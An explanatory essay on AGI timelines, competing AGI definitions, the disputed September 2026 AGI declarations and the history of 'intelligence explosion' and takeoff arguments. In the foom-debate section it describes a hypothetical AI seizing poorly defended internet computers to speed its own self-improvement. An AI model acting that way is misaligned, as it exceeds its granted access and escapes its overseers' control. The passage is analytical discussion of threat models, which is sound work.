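# AGI timelines and the expectation of a sudden AI breakthrough

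## What exactly is predicted when people expect AGI to arrive suddenly?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) loosely means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people can, though precise definitions vary widely. Many people expect AGI to arrive suddenly. They expect a single breakthrough to bring machines to human level or beyond, after which machines will take over whole professions within months and start solving problems that people have failed to solve for generations. Critics call this expectation the "AGI rapture", likening it to a religious hope of sudden deliverance.

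Some people who build and finance AI do talk in these terms. In January 2025, when Donald Trump announced the Stargate data-centre programme, the SoftBank chief Masayoshi Son said that AGI was coming "very, very soon" and that a superintelligence would follow and solve problems nobody had thought solvable. Hanna and Bender (2025) collected similar promises in *The Myth of AGI*. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind suggested that AI scientists could end all disease in five to ten years, the former Google chief Eric Schmidt said AGI would solve climate change, and the investor Marc Andreessen expected AI to "crash wages" while the cost of goods fell towards zero. Hanna and Bender think these promises depend on a term too vague to refer to any particular technology, and that the vagueness benefits people who are raising money. Sceptics at the other end of the debate expect small gains at best,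 according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* (2025).

Son's version combines the claims that AGI will come soon, that it will come suddenly, and that its effects will follow at once and reach everything. Each of these can be true or false separately. AGI could arrive within two years through steady progress that everybody had been watching, or suddenly in 2070 because of a single insight. Even if one company made a sudden breakthrough next spring, it could then spend a decade dealing with regulators, hardware shortages and customers who don't trust the product. Mass job losses don't require AGI, since a cheap system that only answered customer calls would be enough to replace call-centre workers.

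Forecasters use *timeline* to mean a forecast of when AI will reach a stated milestone, ideally given as probabilities over years. *Takeoff* is the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it. The speed of takeoff is a separate question from its date. It is also separate from how abruptly AI reaches human level, though popular talk of a "sudden" AGI tends to confuse these two. *Transformative AI* is AI whose effect on society is comparable to that of the industrial revolution, regardless of how intelligent it is. People who use the term often make this measurable as a tenfold acceleration of economic growth.

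### Four definitions of AGI

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ..." (quoted in Willison, 2026, *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*). Surveys of AI researchers mostly ask about "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) instead. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, gives two very different wordings of that term. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) gives a much more exact definition from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a standing panel of experts and skilled forecasters. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song, Szegedy and colleagues, 2025) adapts the test batteries that psychologists use on people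 and turns the results into a score from 0 to 100%.

| Definition | Compared with | Over what range | What would count as arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter | Humans, not further specified | Most economically valuable work | Autonomous systems outperform people at most such work; no named judge |
| HLMI | A typical human in one wording, humans in general in the other | Most professions, or every task | Adequate work in most professions, or superiority at everything |
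| LEAP | A professional at the 90th percentile, by 2025 performance | At least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation | More than half the panel agrees that a commercial system qualifies, at no more than five times the cost of human labour |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | A well-educated adult | Ten domains of cognition, including reasoning, memory and perception | A full score on the adapted tests |

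The same system could meet one of these definitions and fail another. A model that did every lawyer's and accountant's work superbly, but at ten times their salary, would fail the LEAP definition on price alone, whereas the charter doesn't mention cost. A model with no robot body could meet the LEAP definition but not one that requires "every task", if that includes plumbing. A model could also score perfectly on cognitive tests and still be a poor employee. Hendrycks and colleagues scored GPT-4 at 27% and GPT-5 at 57%, with severe weakness in long-term memory, which most exam-style benchmarks wouldn't measure.

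Wording alone moves forecasts by decades. According to Sarma and colleagues, researchers in one 2023 survey gave a median year of 2047 for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and 2116 for the full automation of labour. So anyone who hears "AGI by such a year" needs to know how AGI is defined. Agreeing on a definition won't end all the disagreement, because people with the same definition, employer and data still come to very different conclusions.

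### Why a date for the machine is no date for its effects

Sarma and colleagues divide the process into three stages. *Capability* is reached when any system can first do the task, probably inside the company that built it. *Deployment* comes when firms have built that capability into widely used products and routines. *Societal transformation* begins when the effects on productivity, labour markets or national security become measurable at scale.

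Computer scientists usually forecast the first stage and economists the last. A researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on labour until 2045 can therefore both be right.

It is unclear how long the gaps last. When American factories adopted electricity, productivity gains across the sector came two to four decades later. Software spreads faster than wiring, and ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months. Sarma and colleagues add that a sufficiently capable AI might help with its own deployment, which electricity could not do, and they warn planners against assuming that the old delays will hold. The ChatGPT figure is limited evidence of shorter delays, however, because trying a chatbot is a shallow form of deployment, and the electrical lag was between adoption and productivity gains.

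The strong expectation is correct only if all three stages happen as a single event and people can recognise the first stage when it happens. In September 2026 there was a chance to see what that recognition would look like.

### September 2026: two declarations and no test

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. At the press briefing, the company's president, Greg Brockman, said the arrival of AGI "might be about this model" and ended with "Welcome to the AGI era", as Axios reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). He personally believed that OpenAI had reached AGI, but left users to decide for themselves.

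Three days later Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, posted without qualification that "AGI has arrived". The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) reports that Nvidia had put $30 billion into OpenAI that February, that Astra had trained on Nvidia's chips, and that Huang was replying to the head of the firm that built the data centre. On the same day OpenAI's own chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published an essay calling for extreme caution and predicting voluntary slowdowns. Huang's financial interest doesn't make him wrong, but he had also made the claim before, telling the podcaster Lex Fridman in March that AGI already existed. Fortune (2026) noted that he was using a measure Fridman had proposed, which was whether an AI could start a technology business and build it up to a value of $1 billion. His September post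 left that measure out. Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the industry, replied that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions" (quoted in Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*).

A week after Astra's release, the AGI Society, a body of researchers in the field, published *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026). The paper noted that no test of AGI is generally accepted, and compared Astra's known results with the tests researchers have proposed over the decades. Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, 72.6% on a test of operating a computer, and 57.2% on Humanity's Last Exam, which covers expert knowledge in many disciplines. For some of the classic tests, including Turing's imitation game, the paper had evidence only from earlier GPT models. On other dimensions, Astra had not been tested directly.

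The society also raised the problem of which system to credit with a result. If AGI is a property of a system, a claim that it has arrived must specify which one. Within days of the declarations, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. OpenAI said that a stronger, internal model had produced the proposed proof and that Astra had then formalised and verified it. The proposed proof is relevant evidence about what OpenAI can build, but producing it can't be credited to Astra.

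The most disputed result came from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of small turn-based games that come without instructions. The player must work out the rules and the goal by experiment, then plan how to reach that goal. People can solve all the games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives two headline scores for the same model, 62.7% and 99.9%.

Most of the difference lies in the harness, the software that passes the game to the model and sends the model's moves back. In the standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, Astra kept only the notes it wrote as it played. The other harness preserved Astra's hidden reasoning between requests and condensed long conversations, so the model could build on its earlier work. Astra scored between 17.5% and 62.7% with the standard harness, depending on how much reasoning effort the testers allowed, and at least 96.7% with the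 other. This suggests that Astra could work out the games well enough and was mostly losing track of what it had already done.

The two figures differ by 37 points, and it seems reasonable to treat either as the one relevant to AGI. ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should manage under the standard conditions, where the model itself must decide what is worth remembering. But human players don't have their train of thought wiped between moves, so the higher figure is arguably the fairer comparison.

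A leap in one measured ability can be real without settling whether AGI has arrived. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than AI, meaning they would need fewer moves. Astra, with its reasoning preserved, used fewer moves than the median person on 96% of levels. ARC Prize called the model a "step-function change" but declined to call it AGI, because the games, unlike the real world, have fixed rules and closed goals.

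Stricter tests can demand too much. Marcus and the policy researcher Miles Brundage proposed ten tasks and would treat success at eight as strong evidence of generality. One task, according to Roytburg (2026) in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, is to write an Oscar-quality screenplay. Very few well-educated adults could do that, and Forrester reasonably objects that several of the ten tasks look more like tests of superintelligence than of AGI.

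Financial markets showed little sign of expecting a transformation. Nvidia's shares fell 2% on the first trading day after Huang's post, although companies closely tied to OpenAI rose. Share prices are hard to interpret, and the economist Basil Halperin told Roytburg to look instead at real interest rates, which should rise by about one percentage point for every extra point of growth people expect. Those rates had climbed three to four points since 2021, partly because of spending on data centres, but Astra added almost nothing to them. Investors can be mistaken, but that week they were pricing in a strong product.

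### Can AGI have a moment of arrival?

In fiction, AGI arrives suddenly. In *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, Musser recalls that HAL 9000 went into operation on 12 January 1992 and that Skynet woke on 29 August 1997. OpenAI's founders seem to have imagined something similar. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Brockman says they had pictured a point in time everyone would agree on, but "it hasn't played out like that at all". He now expects most people's thresholds for AGI to fall around Astra, perhaps one model earlier or later.

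Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford argued in 2023 that AGI already existed, because language models could do things nobody had directly trained them to do. They treated generality and level of ability as separate dimensions. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but not very good. On that view, there is no single threshold to cross. Ben Goertzel, a pioneer of the field, also calls the human level "an arbitrary point".

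Lawyers still had to try to define when AGI arrives, because for years Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology were to lapse once AGI existed. Willison traced the clause through its versions. One agreement reportedly tied AGI to systems able to generate about $100 billion in profit. From October 2025, an independent panel of experts was to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. In April 2026 the two companies, with billions of dollars at stake, chose fixed dates instead. They announced that payments would run "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", and Willison took the clause to be dead.

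Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor go further in *AGI is not a milestone*, asking why, if AGI is so momentous, it isn't obvious when somebody has built it. They argue that no capability threshold will set off sudden effects and that a company's declaration of AGI gives nobody a reason to act. The second point held up well in September 2026. OpenAI delayed Astra to add safety tests because the model might reach the company's "critical" level for cyberattack capability, a narrow, defined threshold, and not because of a declaration of AGI.

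Their first point is much harder to establish, and confusion over what "AGI" means doesn't establish it. A change can be fast even if it has no exact starting point, as nightfall is in the tropics. AI that reaches some narrower threshold, such as being able to carry out nearly all of AI research, might bring abrupt change whether or not anyone agrees to call it AGI.

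## Where did the expectation come from, and is it like a religious prophecy?

The belief that history is accelerating towards a break is older than the computer. In 1904 the American historian Henry Adams derived a "law of acceleration" from the doubling rate of coal extraction. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) recounts his later prediction that progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. By the 1950s the mathematician John von Neumann was talking of an approaching "singularity" after which human affairs could not continue as people knew them. The idea of machines more intelligent than people, which neither man had in mind, came in the 1960s and gave a specific reason to expect a sudden change.

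### Machines that design machines

The reason for this expectation came from the British mathematician I. J. Good, who had worked on codebreaking with Alan Turing. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), Good imagined a machine that could far surpass any person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one such activity, this machine could design better machines than people can. Its successors could do the same, and Good expected the resulting "intelligence explosion" to leave human intelligence far behind. He wrote that people would never need to invent anything else, provided the first such machine was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

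In Good's account, a feedback loop would make the change sudden. Unlike a computer that is merely faster, a cleverer machine would also be a better designer, able to build a machine cleverer still. But Good's argument doesn't establish how fast the loop would run. If each generation were only slightly better than the last and took longer to design, the explosion would fizzle out. He also thought that building the first machine would require a better understanding of the human brain, or of human thought, and he offered a theory of how the brain stores memory and meaning. Even so, he thought it more likely than not that somebody would build the machine in the twentieth century.

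The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge made the idea famous. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) quoted Good and listed four ways to get beyond human intelligence: computers that become "awake", large networks that wake up together with their users, very close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the brain. The first three depended mainly on better hardware. Because hardware had improved at a steady rate for decades, Vinge thought he could estimate a date.

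Vinge explained the suddenness by comparing it with evolution. Most animals adapt no faster than natural selection allows, while people can try out possibilities in their heads and solve many problems thousands of times faster. He thought that minds running such simulations much faster still would be as far beyond people as people are beyond other animals. Developments that people had expected in a million years might then arrive within a century. He expected the trigger to surprise even the researchers responsible, who might have thought they were only adjusting some parameters. He also thought nobody could prevent the change, because every advance in automation gives its owner such an advantage that a ban would let somebody else get there first.

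### The 2008 debate about "foom"

In late 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued on their blogs about whether a single AI could improve itself so quickly that it overtook everyone else. They called this "foom", after the sound of something expanding rapidly. The posts later appeared as a book, Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013), *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*.

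Yudkowsky thought that nearly all past progress had left the source of that progress unchanged. Evolution produced brains, but brains did not redesign evolution. Scientists have accumulated a great deal of knowledge with much the same brains as the first farmers. An AI that could rewrite its own code would remove this limit, and he expected it either to stall early or to take off. In *Hard Takeoff*, one of his posts from the debate, he added several other possible causes of a jump:

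- **A last missing piece.** Humans and chimpanzees share about 95% of their DNA, and the gross anatomy of their brains is similar, yet the difference in what they can do is enormous. A few final changes might turn a mediocre mind into a very powerful one. Yudkowsky said the evidence for this was only suggestive.
- **A windfall of computing power.** An AI that was improving slowly might take over badly defended computers on the internet, or rent a huge number of them. He compared this to adding uranium to a pile until the chain reaction sustains itself.
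- **Hardware waiting for the right program.** Processors run at billions of cycles per second, while neurons fire perhaps a hundred times. If the only thing missing is the right software, finding it could immediately bring high-quality thought up to computer speed.
- **Insight into AI itself.** Yudkowsky expected a further jump once an AI understood the theory of AI well enough to rewrite the field's standard textbook.

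Hanson asked what it would take for an investor to believe a hypothetical company called UberTool, which claims that its tools will improve one another so rapidly, and in such secrecy, that it will eventually burst out and dominate most industries. The closest real case he knew of was Douglas Engelbart, whose team built tools to help it build better tools and in 1968 demonstrated the computer mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and his team dispersed. Hanson concluded that good tools need a few big insights but also thousands of small ones from a large community of builders and users. Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's improvements did little to enhance the people making them.

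Late in the debate, Hanson complained that there wasn't much of a core argument to answer. He estimated that Yudkowsky's AI would have to become over twenty orders of magnitude more capable in roughly a week. Yudkowsky rejected that figure. He expected that bringing an AI to the critical point would take some years, and said that a foom lasting two years would still be enough for his argument.

Hanson also thought change could be fast. He estimated from earlier transitions, such as those to farming and industry, that the next one might bring an economy that doubled every month. But he doubted that one system could get there alone. The main disagreement was over how much of intelligence consists of a few deep insights into how a mind should work, and how much is accumulated detail. A small project could suddenly pull ahead if the insights matter most, but if intelligence is mostly detail,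 the whole economy has to produce that detail, and even very rapid progress would be spread across many firms.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom then classified AI takeoffs by speed in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes, hours or days. He thought the speed depended on how much skilled effort goes into improving a system, divided by how strongly the system resists improvement. Takeoff would be abrupt if the AI came to supply most of the effort while further gains stayed easy. The speed matters because it affects how long people have to react. An AI safety textbook by the French centre CeSIA warns that in a fast takeoff people might get only one chance to make AI safe. It also notes that writers often use "fast takeoff", "hard takeoff" and "foom" as synonyms, but Yudkowsky's two-year foom would only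 be moderate on Bostrom's scale.

### Who first called it a rapture?

Many evangelical Christians believe that at the end of history God will carry the faithful up to heaven, an event called the Rapture. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction traces the comparison to Ken MacLeod's novel *The Cassini Division* (1998), in which a character calls the singularity "the Rapture for nerds". The Los Angeles Review of Books called the phrase "clearly dismissive and ironic". In an interview that Canavan (2008) excerpted on his blog, the novelist Charles Stross credited MacLeod with a slightly different wording, "the rapture of the nerds", which Stross and Cory Doctorow used as the title of a 2012 novel. Stross complained in the same interview that other writers had turned Vinge's idea into "magic pixie dust" that could do anything.

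The phrase "AGI rapture" isn't credited to anyone in particular. It is best treated as a loose label for MacLeod's joke applied to a newer term, not as the name of a doctrine anyone holds. The political scientist Jon Lindsay comes close to the phrase in *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology* (2025), which sums up the prophecy as "Nerds will be raptured". Eschatology is the part of theology that deals with the end of the world.

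Some religious writers have noticed the resemblance too. The day before a predicted Second Coming, *The "Rapture" and the "Singularity" Have Much in Common*, published in the magazine First Things, compared the two beliefs point by point. Believers in both expect a particular moment, a new age, the defeat of death and a better body. The magazine advised transhumanists not to laugh at the people who expected the Second Coming the next day.

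### The critics' argument

The serious critics want to show more than a resemblance. Their arguments differ, but together they come to roughly this:

1. Believers keep promising a date, and the date keeps moving.
2. They expect either salvation or doom, with little in between.
3. They have no agreed definition of what is supposed to arrive.
4. The belief benefits the people who spread it.
5. So the expectation is a faith and not a forecast, and governments and investors shouldn't plan around it.

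The complaint about dates goes back at least to 1993, when Vinge acknowledged the writer Charles Platt's remark that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for thirty years. Good's deadline passed without an ultraintelligent machine. A forecaster who learns something new ought to change the date, but a change is suspicious when nobody can say what evidence prompted it, or when each missed date leaves the believer as confident as before.

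Talk of salvation and doom is easy to find. Lindsay pairs Demis Hassabis's golden age, in which people "travel to the stars and colonize the galaxy", with Yudkowsky's prediction that everybody will die. He also notes that the investor Peter Thiel, who fears that efforts to prevent catastrophe will lead to global tyranny, has named Yudkowsky as a candidate for the Antichrist. Hanna and Bender describe a "robot god" who will either rescue humanity or destroy it, and mention that Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, led staff in chants of "Feel the AGI!" But these are the most quotable people in the debate. Hanson expected enormous change without salvation or doom, and so do many economists who write about AI.

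The lack of a definition is a real problem, as the declarations of September 2026 showed. Lindsay goes further, arguing that accounts of AGI contradict themselves and that anything follows from a contradiction. His main example is a book by Henry Kissinger, Eric Schmidt and Craig Mundie, which predicts that AI will be both a "key determinant of order" and a destabilising force. But AI could be both, just as gunpowder destabilised some states and helped others impose order. The book is still vague about which outcome to expect, which is a weakness in a forecast.

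The critics' best evidence is financial. Lindsay cites a Morgan Stanley estimate that cumulative investment in American data centres will reach $3 trillion by 2029, and notes that AI firms advocate safety rules that would hamper smaller rivals. Hanna and Bender think promises of AGI helped motivate a ten-year ban on state AI laws that the House of Representatives passed in 2025. They see AGI as a cover for abandoning the social contract, because it lets powerful people put off dealing with present problems until a machine can solve them. In *How AGI became the most consequential conspiracy theory of our time*, an essay for *MIT Technology Review*, Heaven (2025) likewise sees AGI as a myth that diverts money and talent from tangible problems and serves the companies that promote it.

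The AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* argues that even the people most vocal about existential risk have sped up the AI industry as much as anyone. But financial interest can't explain every believer's views. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern AI, for example, left Google in 2023 over his fears about the technology.

### Does the resemblance show that the belief is false?

In *The AI Apocalypse*, Ruby Thelot finds the same pattern of chaos followed by peace in AI warnings as in ancient prophecies, and infers that the warnings matter less for policy than as an expression of old anxieties. This doesn't follow. J. Robert Oppenheimer named the first nuclear test Trinity and said the explosion had reminded him of Hindu scripture, and the bomb was real. People tend to use religious language for anything very large and very frightening. An intelligence explosion would be both, so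 we would expect people to describe it that way whether or not the idea was correct.

The critics can only give us a reason to discount testimony. If a chief executive would predict AGI whether or not it was close, the prediction is weak evidence. But anyone can check an argument without trusting the person who made it, so Masayoshi Son's wish to sell data centres doesn't weaken Good's premises. Lindsay puts the chance of AGI by 2041 at approximately zero because he thinks computers lack the commitments to a social world on which judgment depends, not because of the religious comparison. That philosophical claim needs its own defence, and it wouldn't rule out a machine that could design better machines without caring about them.

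Fisher and Severini make the charge more carefully. They think disagreements about AGI are largely about history, and they identify three questions that divide the two sides: whether intelligence can exist outside biology, how far ahead anyone can sensibly predict, and whether innovation will overcome the obstacles it meets. They also distinguish believers who call the transformation inevitable from those who call it only likely.

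Their clearest example of inevitability is the inventor Ray Kurzweil. He accepts that progress in each technology eventually slows, but argues that new technologies take over and keep the overall trend exponential. He extends this trend back to the Big Bang and forward to a singularity in the mid-2040s, which he has called humanity's "destiny". He answered "Not yet" when a documentary maker asked him whether God exists.

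Fisher and Severini say that this sort of certainty requires something closer to faith than to science. They say the weaker, probabilistic case is difficult but not impossible, though they suspect that the strong belief influences it. Bostrom rejected Kurzweil's reasoning and relied on surveys of AI experts instead. But about 68% of the respondents came from conferences run by the people who conducted the surveys, and many may already have shared the singularity outlook.

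They perhaps ask too much of believers, however, in saying that anyone who thinks AGI is near must defend continued exponential progress in technology generally. Good's argument does not require this. Even if progress in medicine, farming and transport were slowing, a feedback loop confined to AI research could still run. Sceptics can be just as attached to a favourite curve. Theodore Modis, Kurzweil's long-standing opponent, argued that growth always levels off. In 2005 he fitted a levelling-off curve to internet use and predicted a ceiling of around 72%, but use in the United States has since passed 90%. He had presented the figure as tentative, but giving a figure made his prediction testable.

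The same standard is a good way to sort believers. Vinge answered Platt's complaint by saying he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He also said that if he was mistaken, hardware improvement would begin to level off in the early 2000s and nothing would ever "wake up". Processor clock speeds did stall in the middle of that decade, but chipmakers added more processors and total computing power kept growing. Many later forecasters have also given dates and definitions that others can check.

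The comparison with prophecy is fair for claims that are hard to disprove. In 2025, Sam Altman announced that "the takeoff has started", but added that it was so far "much less weird than it seems like it should be". If a takeoff can begin without anything strange happening, it's hard to know what observation would show that it hadn't begun. Masayoshi Son's "very, very soon" is also hard to disprove, because it gives no date.

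Yudkowsky falls somewhere in between. In 2008 he declined to make numerical predictions about the course of a takeoff, and a reader objected that he therefore had no grounds to rule out a gradual one. He replied that "human speed" is a very narrow range, and that most processes in the universe run far faster or far slower than people do, so it would be a coincidence if an AI improved at a pace comfortable for humans. The reader answered that people would do the early work and build the parts, which would tie the AI to human speed for at least the first years. Yudkowsky's position rules out long, gradual progress after AI has taken over its own development, but it sets no date by which he would have to concede he was wrong. He has since acknowledged that deep learning advanced faster and earlier than the view he defended against Hanson implied.

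Yudkowsky also disputed that he was telling an end-times story. Hanson had suggested that the drama of the scenario might be biasing him, and Yudkowsky answered that he "would disdain anything so cliched as Armageddon". In his version, people will probably fail at a hard technical problem in an indifferent universe, without any battle between good and evil. Other believers are less bothered by the comparison. Vinge wrote openly about immortality and "benevolent gods", but he still gave a date after which he would be surprised to see the breakthrough happen.

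## How can a jump be told from a steep climb?

When a new AI model beats every earlier one by a wide margin, it may have departed from the earlier trend, or the trend may already have been steep. To tell which, people need a measure, a record of its past values and a rule for extending that record. All three involve choices, and a result that looks like a jump under one set of choices can fit the trend under another.

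### Sizing a jump in years

AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI might develop, calls an advance a *discontinuity* when it lifts some measure far above the level that past progress would have predicted. The size of the discontinuity is the number of years by which the advance came early. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) gives the example of a measure that had been rising by two units a year, stood at 600 five years ago, and has now reached 800 because of a new development. Those 200 units would normally have taken a hundred years but took five, so the discontinuity is 95 years. If a measure grows exponentially, progress is counted in doublings instead of units. On a measure that normally doubles every year, a sudden eightfold increase is three doublings, or a three-year discontinuity.

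The group calls a discontinuity moderate if it equals at least ten years of progress at the earlier rate, and large if it equals at least a hundred. It calls one "robust" if a researcher judges that the earlier trend was clear enough for the new point to be a real departure from it. When the record is sparse or noisy, a point well above the trend line isn't very surprising.

By this standard, an advance has to be larger to count as a jump in a field that already moves quickly. On a measure that doubles every four months, the same eightfold leap equals only one year of progress at the usual rate, and an advance would have to be about a billionfold to equal ten. People would certainly notice if an AI became eight times better overnight at something they cared about, but that improvement would fall far short of AI Impacts' threshold.

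Progress can be fast without being discontinuous. Astral Codex Ten's *davidson on takeoff speeds* compares this to the face of Mount Everest, which is very steep even though points a millimetre apart are at almost the same height. The essay discusses the researcher Tom Davidson's prediction that AI would take about three years to go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them. He expected significantly superhuman AI to follow within another year. Even progress that fast wouldn't require a break in any trend.

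The difference matters mainly because it affects how much warning people get. Anyone who plots a steep but continuous trend can see roughly where it is going, though they may have only months to act. If progress were discontinuous, the plot would show nothing unusual until after the jump.

### Christiano's output test

In 2018 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed a test based on world output rather than AI benchmarks. A takeoff is slow if output doubles over a complete four-year period before the first one-year period in which it doubles, and fast otherwise. Even a slow takeoff would be far faster than any growth the world economy has seen. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19% a year, whereas at 3% a year an economy needs more than twenty years to double.

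AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* applies the same four-to-one ratio to historical estimates of world output. There are only two apparent cases in which output doubled over some period without having doubled earlier in a period four times as long. The first, between 10,000 and 4000 BC, coincides with the beginning of farming, and its records are very sparse. The second is the thousand years between 4000 and 3000 BC, when output doubled after never having done so in as few as 4,000 years. The industrial revolution doesn't qualify. A fast takeoff on Christiano's definition would therefore be the first in about five thousand years.

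The test can classify smooth AI progress as a fast takeoff, as a critic points out in *a slow takeoff might still look fast*. Suppose AI can fully replace people, so that world output is what people produce plus what AI produces. While AI output is tiny, even very rapid growth in it hardly affects the total. If AI output grows tenfold every year and everything else grows 3% a year, the first one-year doubling of the whole economy begins when AI produces only about an eighth as much as people do. Over the previous four years, the economy would have grown by only about a quarter, well short of doubling. This therefore counts as a fast takeoff, even though AI output grew at the same rate throughout.

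Christiano replied that the answer depends on how quickly AI output grows. If it triples every year, the first one-year doubling of the economy doesn't begin until AI produces as much as people do, and by then the economy has doubled over the previous four years. He also expected people and AI to produce more together than they would separately, which would spread the gains over a longer period. The critic thought this effect was small enough to ignore.

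Christiano raised his probability of a fast takeoff, as defined by his own test, from 30% to between 40% and 50%. But nearly all of that was for cases close to the boundary, and his probability of a much more abrupt jump had fallen below 10%.

World output is also a late signal, because it responds only once a new capability is in wide use.

### How steady improvement can look sudden

Suppose a task has 100 steps and a mistake in any of them ruins the result. If a system has the same chance of getting each step right, and the steps are independent, its chance of finishing the task is that chance raised to the 100th power. A system that gets each step right 97% of the time finishes the task about 5% of the time. At 99% per step it finishes about 37% of the time, and at 99.9%, about 90% of the time.

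| Reliability per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 74% | 5% | practically never |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | less than 0.01% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |

Someone who gave the system only ten-step tasks would see a decent tool become very good, while someone who gave it 100-step tasks would see a useless tool become dependable and might reasonably believe there had been a breakthrough. Real work is usually more forgiving, because a system can notice a mistake and go back, and a person can repair an almost-correct result. Errors also tend to cluster at the difficult steps. But the effect remains wherever errors accumulate and nobody catches them.

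Any pass mark can make a steady climb look like a jump. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats a benchmark result as the probability that a model's underlying score, Z, exceeds a threshold, τ. If most scores lie just below τ, a small general improvement pushes many of them above it at once, so the pass rate rises sharply while Z changes smoothly. Researchers have argued for several years about how many of the apparent jumps in language models arise this way.

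### The dispute over "emergent abilities"

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defined an ability as emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, and listed dozens of examples. On a test of simple arithmetic, including three-digit addition, versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), and then improved sharply. On a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, models with about 10 billion parameters or fewer did no better than guessing, while models with 70 to 280 billion did much better. Wei and colleagues concluded that nobody could have predicted these abilities just by extrapolating from the smaller models.

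Even a model's developers can misjudge why it fails a test. The largest version of GPT-3 failed a test of word meanings, and its developers suggested that its architecture or training objective might be the reason. Google later trained PaLM, a larger model of the same general type with 540 billion parameters, and it did clearly better than chance, so greater scale was enough.

Wei and colleagues had already warned that giving credit only for an exact answer could hide gradual gains. On six tasks, they found that models were getting better at predicting the right answer while their scores were still near chance. But they thought the scoring was an incomplete explanation, since jumps also appeared on tasks where the model only had to choose between options.

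The following year, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that scoring could explain much more. Their mathematical model is the multi-step calculation above, with tokens (the fragments of text a model produces one at a time) in place of steps. If a model gets each token right with probability *p* and the answer has *L* tokens, its accuracy is roughly *p* to the power of *L*.

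Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on GPT-3's arithmetic. When they counted how many tokens in each answer were wrong, instead of marking whole answers right or wrong, the jump became a smooth slope. They also gave the models many more problems and found that the small ones got a few answers right, too few to show up in a short test. In BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two scoring rules. One gave a point only for an exact match with the target text, the other only if the model gave the correct option the highest probability. They also created jumps in image models, where nobody had reported any, by choosing a harsher scoring rule.

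This was strong evidence that many reported jumps came from the scoring, but it didn't rule out real ones. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) used scores that give partial credit, including the probability a model assigns to the correct answer, on two multiple-choice tests. Performance still rose sharply once the model's general error in predicting text had fallen below a certain level. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval task that a model can't solve at a given difficulty unless it has a minimum number of layers, regardless of the scoring. This proves that real thresholds are possible, but one specially constructed task can't show how common they are in ordinary work.

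The most interesting result, to my mind the one that best explains why both camps could find support, needs a different experiment.

In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of small models, with those of the same size differing only in their random starting point and the order of their data. They taught the models to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes the models fell into two groups, those that had learned a general method and those that had not, with few in between. As size increased, the share of successful models rose gradually, but the most common result jumped.

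Developers can rarely afford to train a large model more than once at each size. If one run fails and the next, slightly larger one succeeds, they see a leap, even though the larger model may have had only somewhat better odds of success. Zhao and colleagues still found separate groups of successful and failed runs when they used continuous scores, so the jump in an individual model was real. They also found an abrupt minimum size below which no model learned the method, but it was well below the size at which most models succeeded.

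Performance looks smoother across larger collections of models. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a re-analysis of 1,186 models on six benchmarks and 4,569 models on six harder ones. None of the twelve benchmarks showed the classic sharp transition. Pooling so many different models could hide jumps that occur at a different size in each model family, so this is better evidence about the field as a whole than about any one model. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the suddenness of emergent abilities as contested.

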